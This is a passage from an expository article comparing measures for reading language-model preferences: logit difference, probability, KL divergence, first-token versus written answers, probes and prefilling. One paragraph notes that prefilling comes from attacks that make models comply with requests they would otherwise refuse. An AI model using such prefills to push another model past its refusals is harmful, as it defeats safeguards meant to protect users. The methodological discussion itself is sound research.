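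### Where a model recalls a fact

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of measure can change a finding about a real network. Earlier researchers had proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its middle feedforward layers while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". To re-examine this, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. The model gave the right token an average probability of 49 per cent.

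The researchers corrupted each prompt either by replacing its subject with the one from the paired prompt or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. Then they restored the feedforward outputs in windows of five layers, at one text position at a time. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

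| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token dominates when measured by probability. By logit difference, it is slightly ahead when the researchers replace the subject, but behind the middle tokens when they add noise. The two measures also gave different results with other window sizes and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

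One likely reason is that probability exaggerates the larger of two effects when the right answer starts far behind. Suppose two candidates share all the probability and the right one trails by 3 logits. A patch that closes the gap by 3 logits has three times the effect of one that closes it by 1 when measured in logits, but 6.3 times the effect when measured in probability.

The experiment doesn't show which ratio is correct, because nobody knows independently where the model recalls these facts. Zhang and Nanda say they don't treat the earlier proposal as established truth. The name-prediction task provides a better test, because other researchers had already mapped the heads involved.

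### A harmful head that probability missed

In this task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Researchers had already found two attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary". The heads are called 10.7 and 11.10, after their layer and head numbers. Restoring either one in a corrupted run should make "Mary" less likely.

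Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and restored each head in turn on 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. They detected both harmful heads with logit difference but missed head 11.10 with probability.

The corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the threshold for a harmful head at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was not detected. It would have had to lower the probability of "Mary" below 0.003 to cross the threshold.

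A fall of 0.022 from 0.03 removes almost three quarters of the token's probability. The head's effect looked weak only because it was measured by subtracting two small probabilities. When the researchers added noise to the second "John" instead, "Mary" started at 0.13, and probability detected both heads. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, "Mary" started at 0.0005, and probability could no longer detect either head, but logit difference still could.

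The table gives the number of harmful heads found with each measure in four versions of the experiment. KL divergence measures how far the whole next-token distribution is from the one in the clean run.

| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise on second "John" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First two names replaced | 2 | 0 | 0 |
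| Noise on first two names | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the first two names were replaced, logit difference and KL divergence found all three helpful heads that copy the right name to the output, while probability found one.

Zhang and Nanda copied clean activations into corrupted runs, where the right answer is usually improbable, so its probability has little room to fall. In a clean run, "Mary" has a probability of 0.48, which has room to rise or fall. Copying corrupted activations into clean runs should therefore make harmful components easier to see by probability, but Zhang and Nanda didn't test this.

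Results on other tasks were more mixed. For "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", the model should complete the second year with a number above 45. When one number in the prompt was replaced, logit difference flagged five heads, four of which earlier studies had also found. Probability flagged three of those four. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, logit difference flagged seven combinations of head and position, while probability flagged two. The longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, since those two combinations involved heads that earlier work had found to move the answer directly to the output. Probability also gave the least noisy results when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with noise.

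Dividing a probability change by its baseline doesn't solve the problem. A study of arithmetic in GPT-J used such a measure and found a very sharp peak at certain layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak and traced it to tiny denominators. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a relative change of 99, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.50 is a relative change of 4. The corresponding changes in natural log probability are 4.6 and 1.6.

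### Partial effects and changed answers

Most components in a large network can't change an answer alone, and a flip rate gives no credit for a partial push. Makelov and colleagues compared it with a measure based on the logit difference in the same name-prediction task. They patched between prompts that differ only in which of the two names comes first, with the aim of making GPT-2 small predict the repeated name. Their main measure is the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

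decrease = 1 − (logit difference after patching) / (logit difference before)

A value of 0 per cent means no change, 100 per cent means the two names are tied, and a value above 100 per cent means the preference has reversed. Another measure was the share of patches after which the model predicted the repeated name.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
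| One direction in feedforward layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| All of feedforward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by training | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Before patching, the right name led by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. A decrease of 46.7 per cent leaves a lead of about 1.9 logits, or odds of 6.5 to 1. The right name still ranks above the other, so the flip rate is close to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size is important because three such components together would reliably change the prediction. If their effects are additive, the three would reduce the lead by 140 per cent.

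But the 46.7 per cent is also the paper's main example of a misleading result. Replacing all of layer 8's activation did not move the answer towards the repeated name, even though replacing one direction within it moved the answer almost halfway. The direction combines a part that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally almost the same in both prompts. Patching the direction transfers the variation from the first part to the second and opens a path that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

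The patch changes the logit difference, but this isn't evidence that the model normally relies on that direction. The search method selected the direction for its effect on the logit difference, so a large score was expected. Two controls revealed this problem. One patched the whole layer, and the other patched only the part of the direction that can affect the output, which reduced the decrease to 13.5 per cent.

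An average decrease can also suggest more changed answers than there are. Makelov and colleagues read a value above 100 per cent as a sign that the patch reverses the preference on most prompts. In the last row of the table, the average is 111.5 per cent, but fewer than half the predictions changed. Large reversals on a minority of prompts could produce this. For example, decreases of 80, 80 and 180 per cent average 113 per cent, though only one of the three is a reversal. Prompts that start with a very small lead could have the same effect, because the formula divides by that lead.

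### Log ratios of sets of spellings

The logit difference compares two tokens, but an answer often has several spellings. One solution is to add up the probabilities on each side before taking the logarithm of their ratio. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, does this in a study of how models judge whether an action is morally acceptable:

score = ln(sum of p over the accepting tokens) − ln(sum of p over the rejecting tokens)

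The accepting tokens are "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and the rejecting tokens are "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no". The rest of the vocabulary cancels out, as it does with a pair of tokens.

The log ratio for several spellings can differ in sign from the logit difference for a single pair. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the logit of " Yes" is 0.18 higher than that of " No", but the log ratio of all the listed spellings is −0.26, because the forms of "no" have more total probability mass.

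Shi chose a logarithmic scale because the models' answers were nearly all-or-nothing. On 59 per cent of the benchmark examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, which leaves little room for it to fall and makes many real effects look negligible. The experiments used steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state, along a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering raised the average score by 2.0 on rule-based questions whose correct answer was "Acceptable". That multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 7.6, although overall accuracy rose only from 0.613 to 0.650.

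Random vectors are an important control because the score responds to almost any disturbance. At a lower steering strength, Shi's direction moved the score by an average of 1.72 in absolute value, while two random directions moved it by 0.78 and 0.64. So disturbing the model in a random direction could account for between a third and a half of a shift that size.

Summing the spellings' probabilities also makes the score less additive. If a component adds 1 to every accepting token's logit, the score rises by 1. If it adds 1 to only one spelling's logit, the score rises by 0.62 when that spelling has half of the accepting mass, and by 0.16 when it has a tenth. When the changes to the logits are small, a component's effect on each side is roughly its average effect on the spellings' logits, weighted by their shares of that side's mass.

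In the task with the years, Zhang and Nanda summed the logits themselves, subtracting the total for all numbers below the given year from the total for all those above it. This measure is still strictly additive, but it gives an implausible year as much weight as a likely one. It also depends on how many numbers are on each side. For 1745, 54 two-digit endings are above 45 and 45 are below it, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the measure by 9 without changing any probability. Setting the average logit to zero removes this ambiguity, which the log ratio of summed probabilities doesn't have.

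### Which competitor to subtract

A logit difference requires a second token, and the choice of that token determines which effects cancel. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logits of all French cities. This raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 relative to "Rome" but leaves it unchanged relative to "Lyon". Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" therefore shows how the model selects the country, while comparing it with "Lyon" shows how the model selects the city within France.

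Some experiments supply a natural competitor to the correct answer. If the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum, the competitor is "Rome", the right answer to that prompt. Adding noise doesn't supply a competitor, because it doesn't turn the prompt into a question with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda therefore used the competitor from the matching experiment with a replaced subject. That competitor may not be the token that the model is about to produce. If "Paris" has probability 0.30, "Rome" 0.001 and "Lyon" 0.50, the logit for "Paris" is 5.7 higher than the logit for "Rome", but greedy decoding outputs "Lyon".

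Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested how much the competitor's rank matters when estimating a model's certainty from logit differences. At each token of a response, they subtracted a lower-ranked token's logit from the top token's, then averaged the differences over the response. They then measured how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one to the same question, where 0.5 is chance. Across five reasoning models and three sets of mathematics and science questions, this proportion rose from 0.614 with the third-ranked token as competitor to 0.625 with the eleventh, then stayed almost flat up to the hundredth.

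The effect of the competing token's rank varied between models. Moving from the third-ranked token to the hundredth raised the result from 0.635 to 0.668 for Qwen3-8B, barely changed it for the two Gemma models, and lowered it from 0.506 to 0.496 for GPT-OSS-20B. The choice between measures had a larger effect. In the main comparison, the gap to the twentieth-ranked token scored 0.615 on average, against 0.528 for the log probability of the top token alone. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the most familiar version of the measure, the gap to the second-ranked token. A gap to a much lower-ranked token reflects how concentrated the distribution is more than it reflects a choice between two plausible words.

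Xu studied what separates the two most probable tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. Raising both logits equally doesn't change which one the model prefers, but a much smaller change to their difference can reverse the preference. Xu sorted the directions of the final state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them and took the weakest 5 per cent. In ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, replacing the state's component in those directions with its average moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted distribution several times as much.

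This is because plausible tokens tend to differ along these weak directions. A random direction would have a 5 per cent share in this band, and the difference between the two leading tokens' unembedding columns had several times that. Much of this was true of frequent tokens in general, but the leading pair's share was still 1.29 to 1.59 times that of pairs matched for frequency. The final normalisation didn't fully explain the effect either. When Xu recomputed the scale after each change and removed the part of the logit change that only rescaled all the logits, the weak directions still had the larger effect on the prediction in every model.

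This supports measuring the difference between leading tokens instead of the total movement of all the logits. But the runner-up isn't always the right token to compare with the top one. Changing the weak directions replaced the top token in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, against 10 to 29 per cent for random changes. In eight of the ten models, the new top token was less often the old runner-up than after random changes. Between 44 and 64 per cent of the additional change in the prediction came from probability moving between the leading pair and all other tokens, which the pair's logit difference doesn't measure.

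### Damaged rivals and improbable pairs

A logit difference can increase because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this ambiguity especially worrying when researchers copy clean activations into a corrupted run, because that run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that disrupts the model and flattens its distribution then lowers the wrong answer's probability most.

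Suppose the corrupted run gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.02, so the logit difference for "Paris" over "Rome" is −3.81. The clean run swaps these probabilities, so its difference is +3.81. A disruptive patch then lowers "Rome" to 0.01 and "Paris" to 0.002 and spreads the remaining probability over other tokens. The difference rises to −1.61, which gives a normalised effect of 2.20 / 7.61, or 29 per cent recovery, even though the patch made "Paris" ten times less likely. A patch that made every token in the vocabulary equally likely would score 50 per cent, because the difference would be zero.

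Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits or log probabilities separately. In this example, the log probability of "Paris" falls by 2.3, so the damage is visible there. The individual logits are less conclusive, because they also change when every token's logit shifts by the same amount.

The logit difference also doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce either token. Xu's formula for small changes in the prediction sums the squared change in the logit difference over every pair of tokens, weighting each pair by the product of its two probabilities. A pair with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0003 has a millionth of the weight of a pair with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, so an equal shift in its logit difference has almost no effect on what the model writes.

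*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports both logits and probabilities in a study of multiple-choice questions. Logits can reveal that a component pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability is already close to zero and the effect no longer shows up there. Logits also measure each component's direct contribution, separate from the effect of normalisation. Probabilities show how the answer letters compare with the rest of the vocabulary, and they put models with differently sized logits on a common scale.

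In one case that Wiegreffe and colleagues report, comparing only the answer letters would be misleading. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, the internal states of Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high logits to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. At an earlier layer, the logit difference between Q and Z could be large even though neither letter ranked near the top. They also plot the highest score of any token outside the options at every layer, which shows when an option becomes the highest-scoring token in the full vocabulary.

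## The case against relying on the next token alone

Rank, probability and the logit difference all describe a model's scores at one position in a text. But people who ask which answer a model prefers usually want to know what it would write in full, whether it would give the same answer if the question were worded differently, or whether it has learned which answer is right. The scores at a single position can mislead readers about all three. Switching measures doesn't solve this, because they are all computed from the same logits.

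### First tokens and written answers

Chat models often open a reply with "Sure" or "I" instead of an option letter. The option letter that ranks highest at the first token may not be the one the model goes on to choose. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues measured how often the two differ in six Llama 2 and Mistral models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 414 survey questions about public issues, and presented each question ten times with the options in different orders. They compared the top-ranked option letter with the option the model chose in its full reply, written by greedy decoding. A trained classifier identified the chosen option, and it matched human labels on 99 per cent of survey replies.

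The table shows the MMLU results. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter.

| Model | Readings that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
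| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

As in the comparison of number formats, the two readings can have similar accuracies and still disagree on many questions. For Llama 2 7B, they differ on half the questions, but their accuracies are only 6 percentage points apart.

On the survey questions, the mismatch was 66.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 per cent for the 70B model. Refusals explain part of it. Llama 2 7B refused to answer as many as half of the survey questions and every MMLU question in the subject "moral scenarios". The option letters still have scores when a model refuses, so someone reading only the first token would record an opinion the model didn't give.

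The written answers also varied less when the options changed order. Under the loosest instruction, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's ten answers was 1.19 by first token and 0.41 by written answer, where 0 means the same answer every time. Mixtral showed the reverse, with 0.52 by first token and 0.68 by written answer. Some of Llama's consistency may come from its refusals, since refusing under every order counts as giving the same answer.

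*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on MMLU, is less open to that objection because refusals were less common there. The researchers added typos, swapped words and reordered options, and reordering had the largest effect. Under reordering, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's answers (lower is steadier) was 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by written answer, and Gemma 7B's was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, which usually starts with the letter, both were 0.52, and its first-token answers were slightly steadier under typos. The advantage of written answers therefore depends on how often the two readings disagree. Because Gemma usually begins with "Answer:", the researchers also read the letters at its third token, which helped a little, but the written answers were still steadier.

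### Letters and positions

A model can favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Suppose a question has two options, the content of the right one adds 1 logit to its letter, and "A" gets a bonus of 1.5 whatever it labels. If the right answer is under B, A leads by 0.5, and the model is wrong by rank, probability and logit difference. If the right answer is under A, it leads by 2.5, so the model looks much surer than the content warrants. Averaging the right answer's two logit differences, 2.5 and −0.5, gives 1.0 and removes the bonus. Averaging the ranks gives a tie, because each answer comes first once.

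*Look at the Text* measures this bias by how much a model's recall varies between answer letters. Recall for A, for example, is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right. If the recalls for A to D are 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, their standard deviation is 0.19, while a model with no letter bias would score near 0. Written answers showed less bias than first tokens in every model except Mistral. The paper also tests PriDe, a method that estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the first-token probabilities. In Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where the first token and the written answer disagreed more than half the time, written answers were less biased than even the corrected first-token answers.

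Shuffling the contents while A stays first can't separate a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first position. A result from *My Answer is C* isolates the effect of the letter better. When the survey prompt included a format example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was C about 85 per cent of the time. With an instruction to start with a letter and no example, it was C 32.1 per cent of the time. The written answers under the example were spread more evenly, but the example affected them too. When the researchers changed it to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token readings and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

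Label bias can also make a model look incapable. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends checking whether nearly all predictions fall on one label before concluding that a model with near-chance accuracy can't do a task. If they do, adding a constant offset to the scores may reveal an ability that the top-ranked label doesn't show. A small set of unlabeled examples is enough to fit the offset.

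### Newer models and reasoning passages

The most likely first token is still often not an option label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MMLU, the top token in the full vocabulary was a bare option label for 85.9 per cent of questions with Qwen-2-7B, but for only 10.7 per cent with Phi-4 and 9.5 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. Even when the top token is a valid letter, it may not be the model's answer, since "A" could be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

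Yet ranking only the option letters gave an accuracy of 76.4 per cent for Phi-4 and 63.1 per cent for Llama, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The ranking therefore contained much information about the right answer, even though these models' next token was usually not an option letter.

In other cases the next-token probabilities lack that information. In the forecasting task where Qwen3-4B started to answer the quoted question, Guo and colleagues tested whether the forecasts predicted a reader's success on 240 passages. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts scored 0.493 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models usually answered the question before giving a forecast, so the scores came from too early a position. Deleting the quoted question's instruction to reply with a letter stopped all three models from starting their replies with one.

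Models that reason before answering make the choice of position harder still. The first token of their output starts the reasoning, so researchers have to read the answer after it, and the result then depends on the particular passage the model wrote. The overall probability of an answer is an average over passages:

P(answer) = Σ P(passage) × P(answer | passage)

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's reasoning passages lead to "Yes" and 40 per cent to "No", and after each passage the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "Yes" is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 0.60, which corresponds to a log ratio of 0.40. But after any single passage, the probability of "Yes" is either 0.99 or 0.01, a logit difference of +4.6 or −4.6, so measuring there can make a weak preference look overwhelming in either direction. The first token may also not identify the answer,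 as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found when different answers began with the same token.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, including Qwen3 with reasoning turned on. The models predicted how people with given characteristics had answered political surveys, producing 32 million simulated responses. Methods based on token probabilities gave more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models, even though the researchers read those models' first-token probabilities after the reasoning.

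Answers read from first-token probabilities also agreed poorly when the researchers reversed the options or replaced full-text options with letters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when they answered freely and then classified their own replies. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for such surveys, advises against token-probability methods altogether. These studies evaluate the answers against human responses, so they are better evidence of how stable a reading is than of what a model prefers.

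Sometimes the probabilities aren't available. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could not obtain them for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested.

### Knowledge that output probabilities miss

*Inside-Out* tests whether a model can know an answer that it would almost never write. For each question, the researchers list plausible answers, mark them right or wrong, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which a scoring method gives the right answer the higher score. K* is 1 if the right answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

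The external scoring methods use only output probabilities. They are the probability of the full answer, its per-token average, and P(True), the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a probe, a linear classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct.

The test set had about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name is similar to a BMW engine's.

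| Answer | Correct | Full-answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score is below 0.5, so it would reject every answer in the table if used as a yes-or-no classifier with that threshold.

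The probe beat the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was 40 per cent higher on average, with gains ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. On 9 per cent of the questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, which also required that no other wording of the right answer appeared, the figure was 7.2 per cent. An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would be missing from 1,000 samples only about one time in twenty, so most of these answers probably had lower probabilities.

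These results show that a model can have information about an answer even when it gives that answer a very low output probability. But the probe is given each answer to score, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The probe was also trained on labelled examples to learn which features of the internal state go with correct answers. The formal definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, but the study tested only three, with a single wording of each question. The output probabilities were also a fair forecast of what the model would write, as with the 0.761 that Gemma gave "BMW".

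Reasoning can bring out some of this knowledge. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning on and off in two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, even on simple factual questions. They then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation mattered, but real reasoning helped most.

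A next-token reading can understate what a model is able to recall, whether it is taken before or after the model reasons. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that best retrieves facts.

### Tokens that lead to right answers

In a long solution, a token's probability is also a poor predictor of whether choosing it will lead to a right answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*.

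1. Take 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one attempt at each, pick a position where the next-token distribution has high entropy.
2. Keep every token with a probability of at least 0.01 at that position. This gave 2,715 candidates in all.
3. Append each candidate and sample 128 continuations. The share that reach the right answer is the candidate's long-horizon value.
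4. Subtract the average value of all candidates at that position, so that the difficulty of the problem cancels.

The best and worst candidates at a position differed in value by 7.3 percentage points on average. The researchers trained sparse linear probes to predict the candidates' relative values from the model's internal state just after it processed each one. They compared these probes with the candidate's log probability and its probability rank. The main score, pairwise AUC, measures how well a method orders two candidates at the same position whose values differ by at least 8 points. A score of 50 is chance. Regret is the value lost by taking a method's top choice instead of the best candidate.

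| Method | Pairwise AUC | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 3.55 |
| Log probability | 50.9 | 3.46 |
| Probability rank | 52.4 | 3.46 |
| Best probe on whole-layer states | 56.6 | 3.39 |
| Best probe on attention outputs | 56.8 | 3.35 |
| Best probe on feedforward outputs | 58.7 | 3.23 |

Log probability and rank always pick the same token, so their regret is identical. Their AUCs differ because AUC is calculated on pairs pooled from all positions, so it depends on the size of each score difference as well as its direction.

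Both baselines are close to chance, but the probes are only modestly better. The three probe figures are the best from many combinations of layer and number of dimensions, so they are somewhat optimistic. Control probes with random dimensions or shuffled values scored about 50, but they used combinations already chosen for high scores, so they don't correct for the selection. The target is also noisy. At a success rate near one half, 128 continuations give a standard error of about 4.4 points, so an 8-point difference between two candidates can easily arise by chance. This noise would lower every method's score, including the baselines'.

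The researchers then used a probe to choose tokens during generation on 100 problems held out from its training. With up to 64 interventions per solution, accuracy was 54.5 per cent, against 50.2 per cent for ordinary sampling. The gain of 4.3 points had a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 8.3. Always taking the most probable candidate gave 50.6 per cent, and choosing one at random gave 51.8 per cent, so the probe beat random choice by only 2.7 points.

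A model can also strongly prefer one opening token when the choice makes almost no difference to whether its answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth-ranked token about 0.0000003, a logit difference of about 15. Forcing the model to start with each of the top 20 tokens in turn barely changed its accuracy.

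### What prefilling repairs

The main practical response is to read the next token at a point where the model is due to answer. Cappelletti and colleagues do this by prefilling the start of the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:" and then reading the next token. On MMLU, this raised the share of questions on which an option label ranked first from 9.5 to 99.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7 to 41.2 per cent for Phi-4. Average accuracy over 14 tests rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. Llama's probabilities also matched its accuracy more closely.

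In the study by Guo and colleagues, a similar opening raised the Qwen3 forecasts from 0.493 to 0.615, which is better than chance but still weak. In the survey study by Ahnert and colleagues, the opening "My answer is" left agreement across option formats at 0.32 in the largest models. Forcing the reply into a fixed format that allowed only valid options raised agreement to 0.74, nearly as high as for free answers. Under greedy decoding, that method still picks an answer by comparing next-token scores, so part of the problem is where researchers read the scores, not the scores themselves.

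Changing the measure can also fix some readings. Guo and colleagues examined P(True) in lm-polygraph, a library for estimating models' confidence. On MMLU, Qwen3-14B's top token was an answer letter on all 500 items, and the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was almost zero. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the library's score was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position, which depends only on their logit difference, raised it to 0.660, and to 0.860 on trivia questions. But the Qwen3 forecasts remained at chance after rescaling, so a low probability mass is a reason to test a reading rather than proof that it is useless. *Inside-Out* also uses the raw probability of "True". If its models had the same problem, rescaling might narrow the gap between external and internal knowledge.

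However, prefilling measures the model's preference after words that the model didn't generate. The technique comes from attacks that make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. A survey answer read after "my answer is" may therefore be one that the model would decline to give without the prefill. Prefilling can also skip reasoning that would have changed the answer. It doesn't show whether the answer would change with different wording, and it can't recover a fact that the model recognises but rarely produces.

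Next-token measures still take far less compute than the alternatives. One run of the model gives the whole distribution with no sampling error, while Yang and colleagues needed 347,520 continuations to estimate the values of candidates at 500 positions. Written answers are also an imperfect standard. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) notes that models' written justifications may not reflect how they reached an answer, so the full reply is better evidence of what a model chose than of why.

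Next-token scores are hard to replace for tracing mechanisms, because an intervention can shift them without changing the written answer or a token's rank. But if the model is about to write "Sure", an experiment on the logit difference between "A" and "B" at that position explains only how the network orders two tokens it won't produce there. To connect the result to the model's answer, researchers also have to apply the intervention while the model writes its reply and check which option it chooses.

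## Experiments in which the measures disagree

When a study records both a model's choices and its probabilities, an edit to the prompt can seem to favour an option on one measure and disfavour it on the other. Sometimes this happens because a count of changed choices ignores how far each probability moved. But the two results may also come from different prompts or items, in which case the difference between rank and probability may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

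### An irrelevant sentence in the right place

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether the reason a model gives for rejecting an option affects its decision. The model sees a question and four or six candidates, each with a short profile. It picks one, then names a rival it ruled out and says what the rival's profile lacks. Rastogi then adds one sentence to one profile and asks the question again. There are four versions of this edit:

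- the missing fact, added to the rejected rival's profile
- an irrelevant sentence of similar length, added to the rival's profile
- the missing fact, added to the profile of a third option that the model never mentioned
- the irrelevant sentence, added to the third option's profile

The added fact doesn't have to be true, because the only flaw given in the model's output was that the profile omitted it. Rastogi used greedy decoding and repeated every question without an edit. The choice stayed the same in all 1,264 repeats, so any change after an edit comes from the edit.

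On one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead didn't change its choice. Yet the irrelevant sentence raised the probability of the film's letter, measured with a separate prompt, more than the relevant one did (from 0.055 to 0.089, compared with 0.079).

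Rastogi's largest run had three parts, with six models and 1,264 items in all. The table covers the part with six options, which tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 563 items. The second column gives the number of items on which only one of the two edits moved the choice to the edited option. The p-values are corrected for twelve tests. The last column gives the first edit's mean probability change minus the second's.

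| First edit against second edit | Only first / only second | Corrected p | Difference in probability change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at the rival | 32 / 15 | 0.149 | +0.037 (0.019 to 0.057) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at the third option | 22 / 5 | 0.017 | +0.024 (0.012 to 0.037) |
| Missing fact at the rival against the third option | 51 / 25 | 0.035 | −0.015 (−0.040 to 0.010) |
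| Irrelevant sentence at the rival against the third option | 36 / 9 | 0.0008 | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.007) |

The measures disagree in the last row. The same irrelevant sentence attracted the model's choice more often when added to the rival than to the third option, but the mean change in probability was 2.6 percentage points lower for the rival.

Across the three parts of the run, the measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons between the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons between locations. In three of those four, the interval for the probability difference includes zero, so only the last row of the table is a clear reversal.

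The measures also differ in how often they detect an effect. The probability interval is entirely above zero in all six comparisons between the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence, but only two of the six choice results remain significant after correction for multiple testing. Probability can reflect shifts that are too small to change a choice. However, Rastogi did not correct the probability results, so the two measures were not tested to the same standard.

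### Three explanations that failed

Rastogi tested three explanations for the reversal. The first was a ceiling effect. If the rival starts with a high probability, a small increase can rank it first, but its probability has little room to rise. If this explained the reversal, dividing each change by the available room should shrink the difference between the locations. Instead, the difference grew from −0.026 to −0.082 after trimming and rescaling. The average starting probabilities, 0.140 for the rival and 0.060 for the third option, also leave plenty of room to rise.

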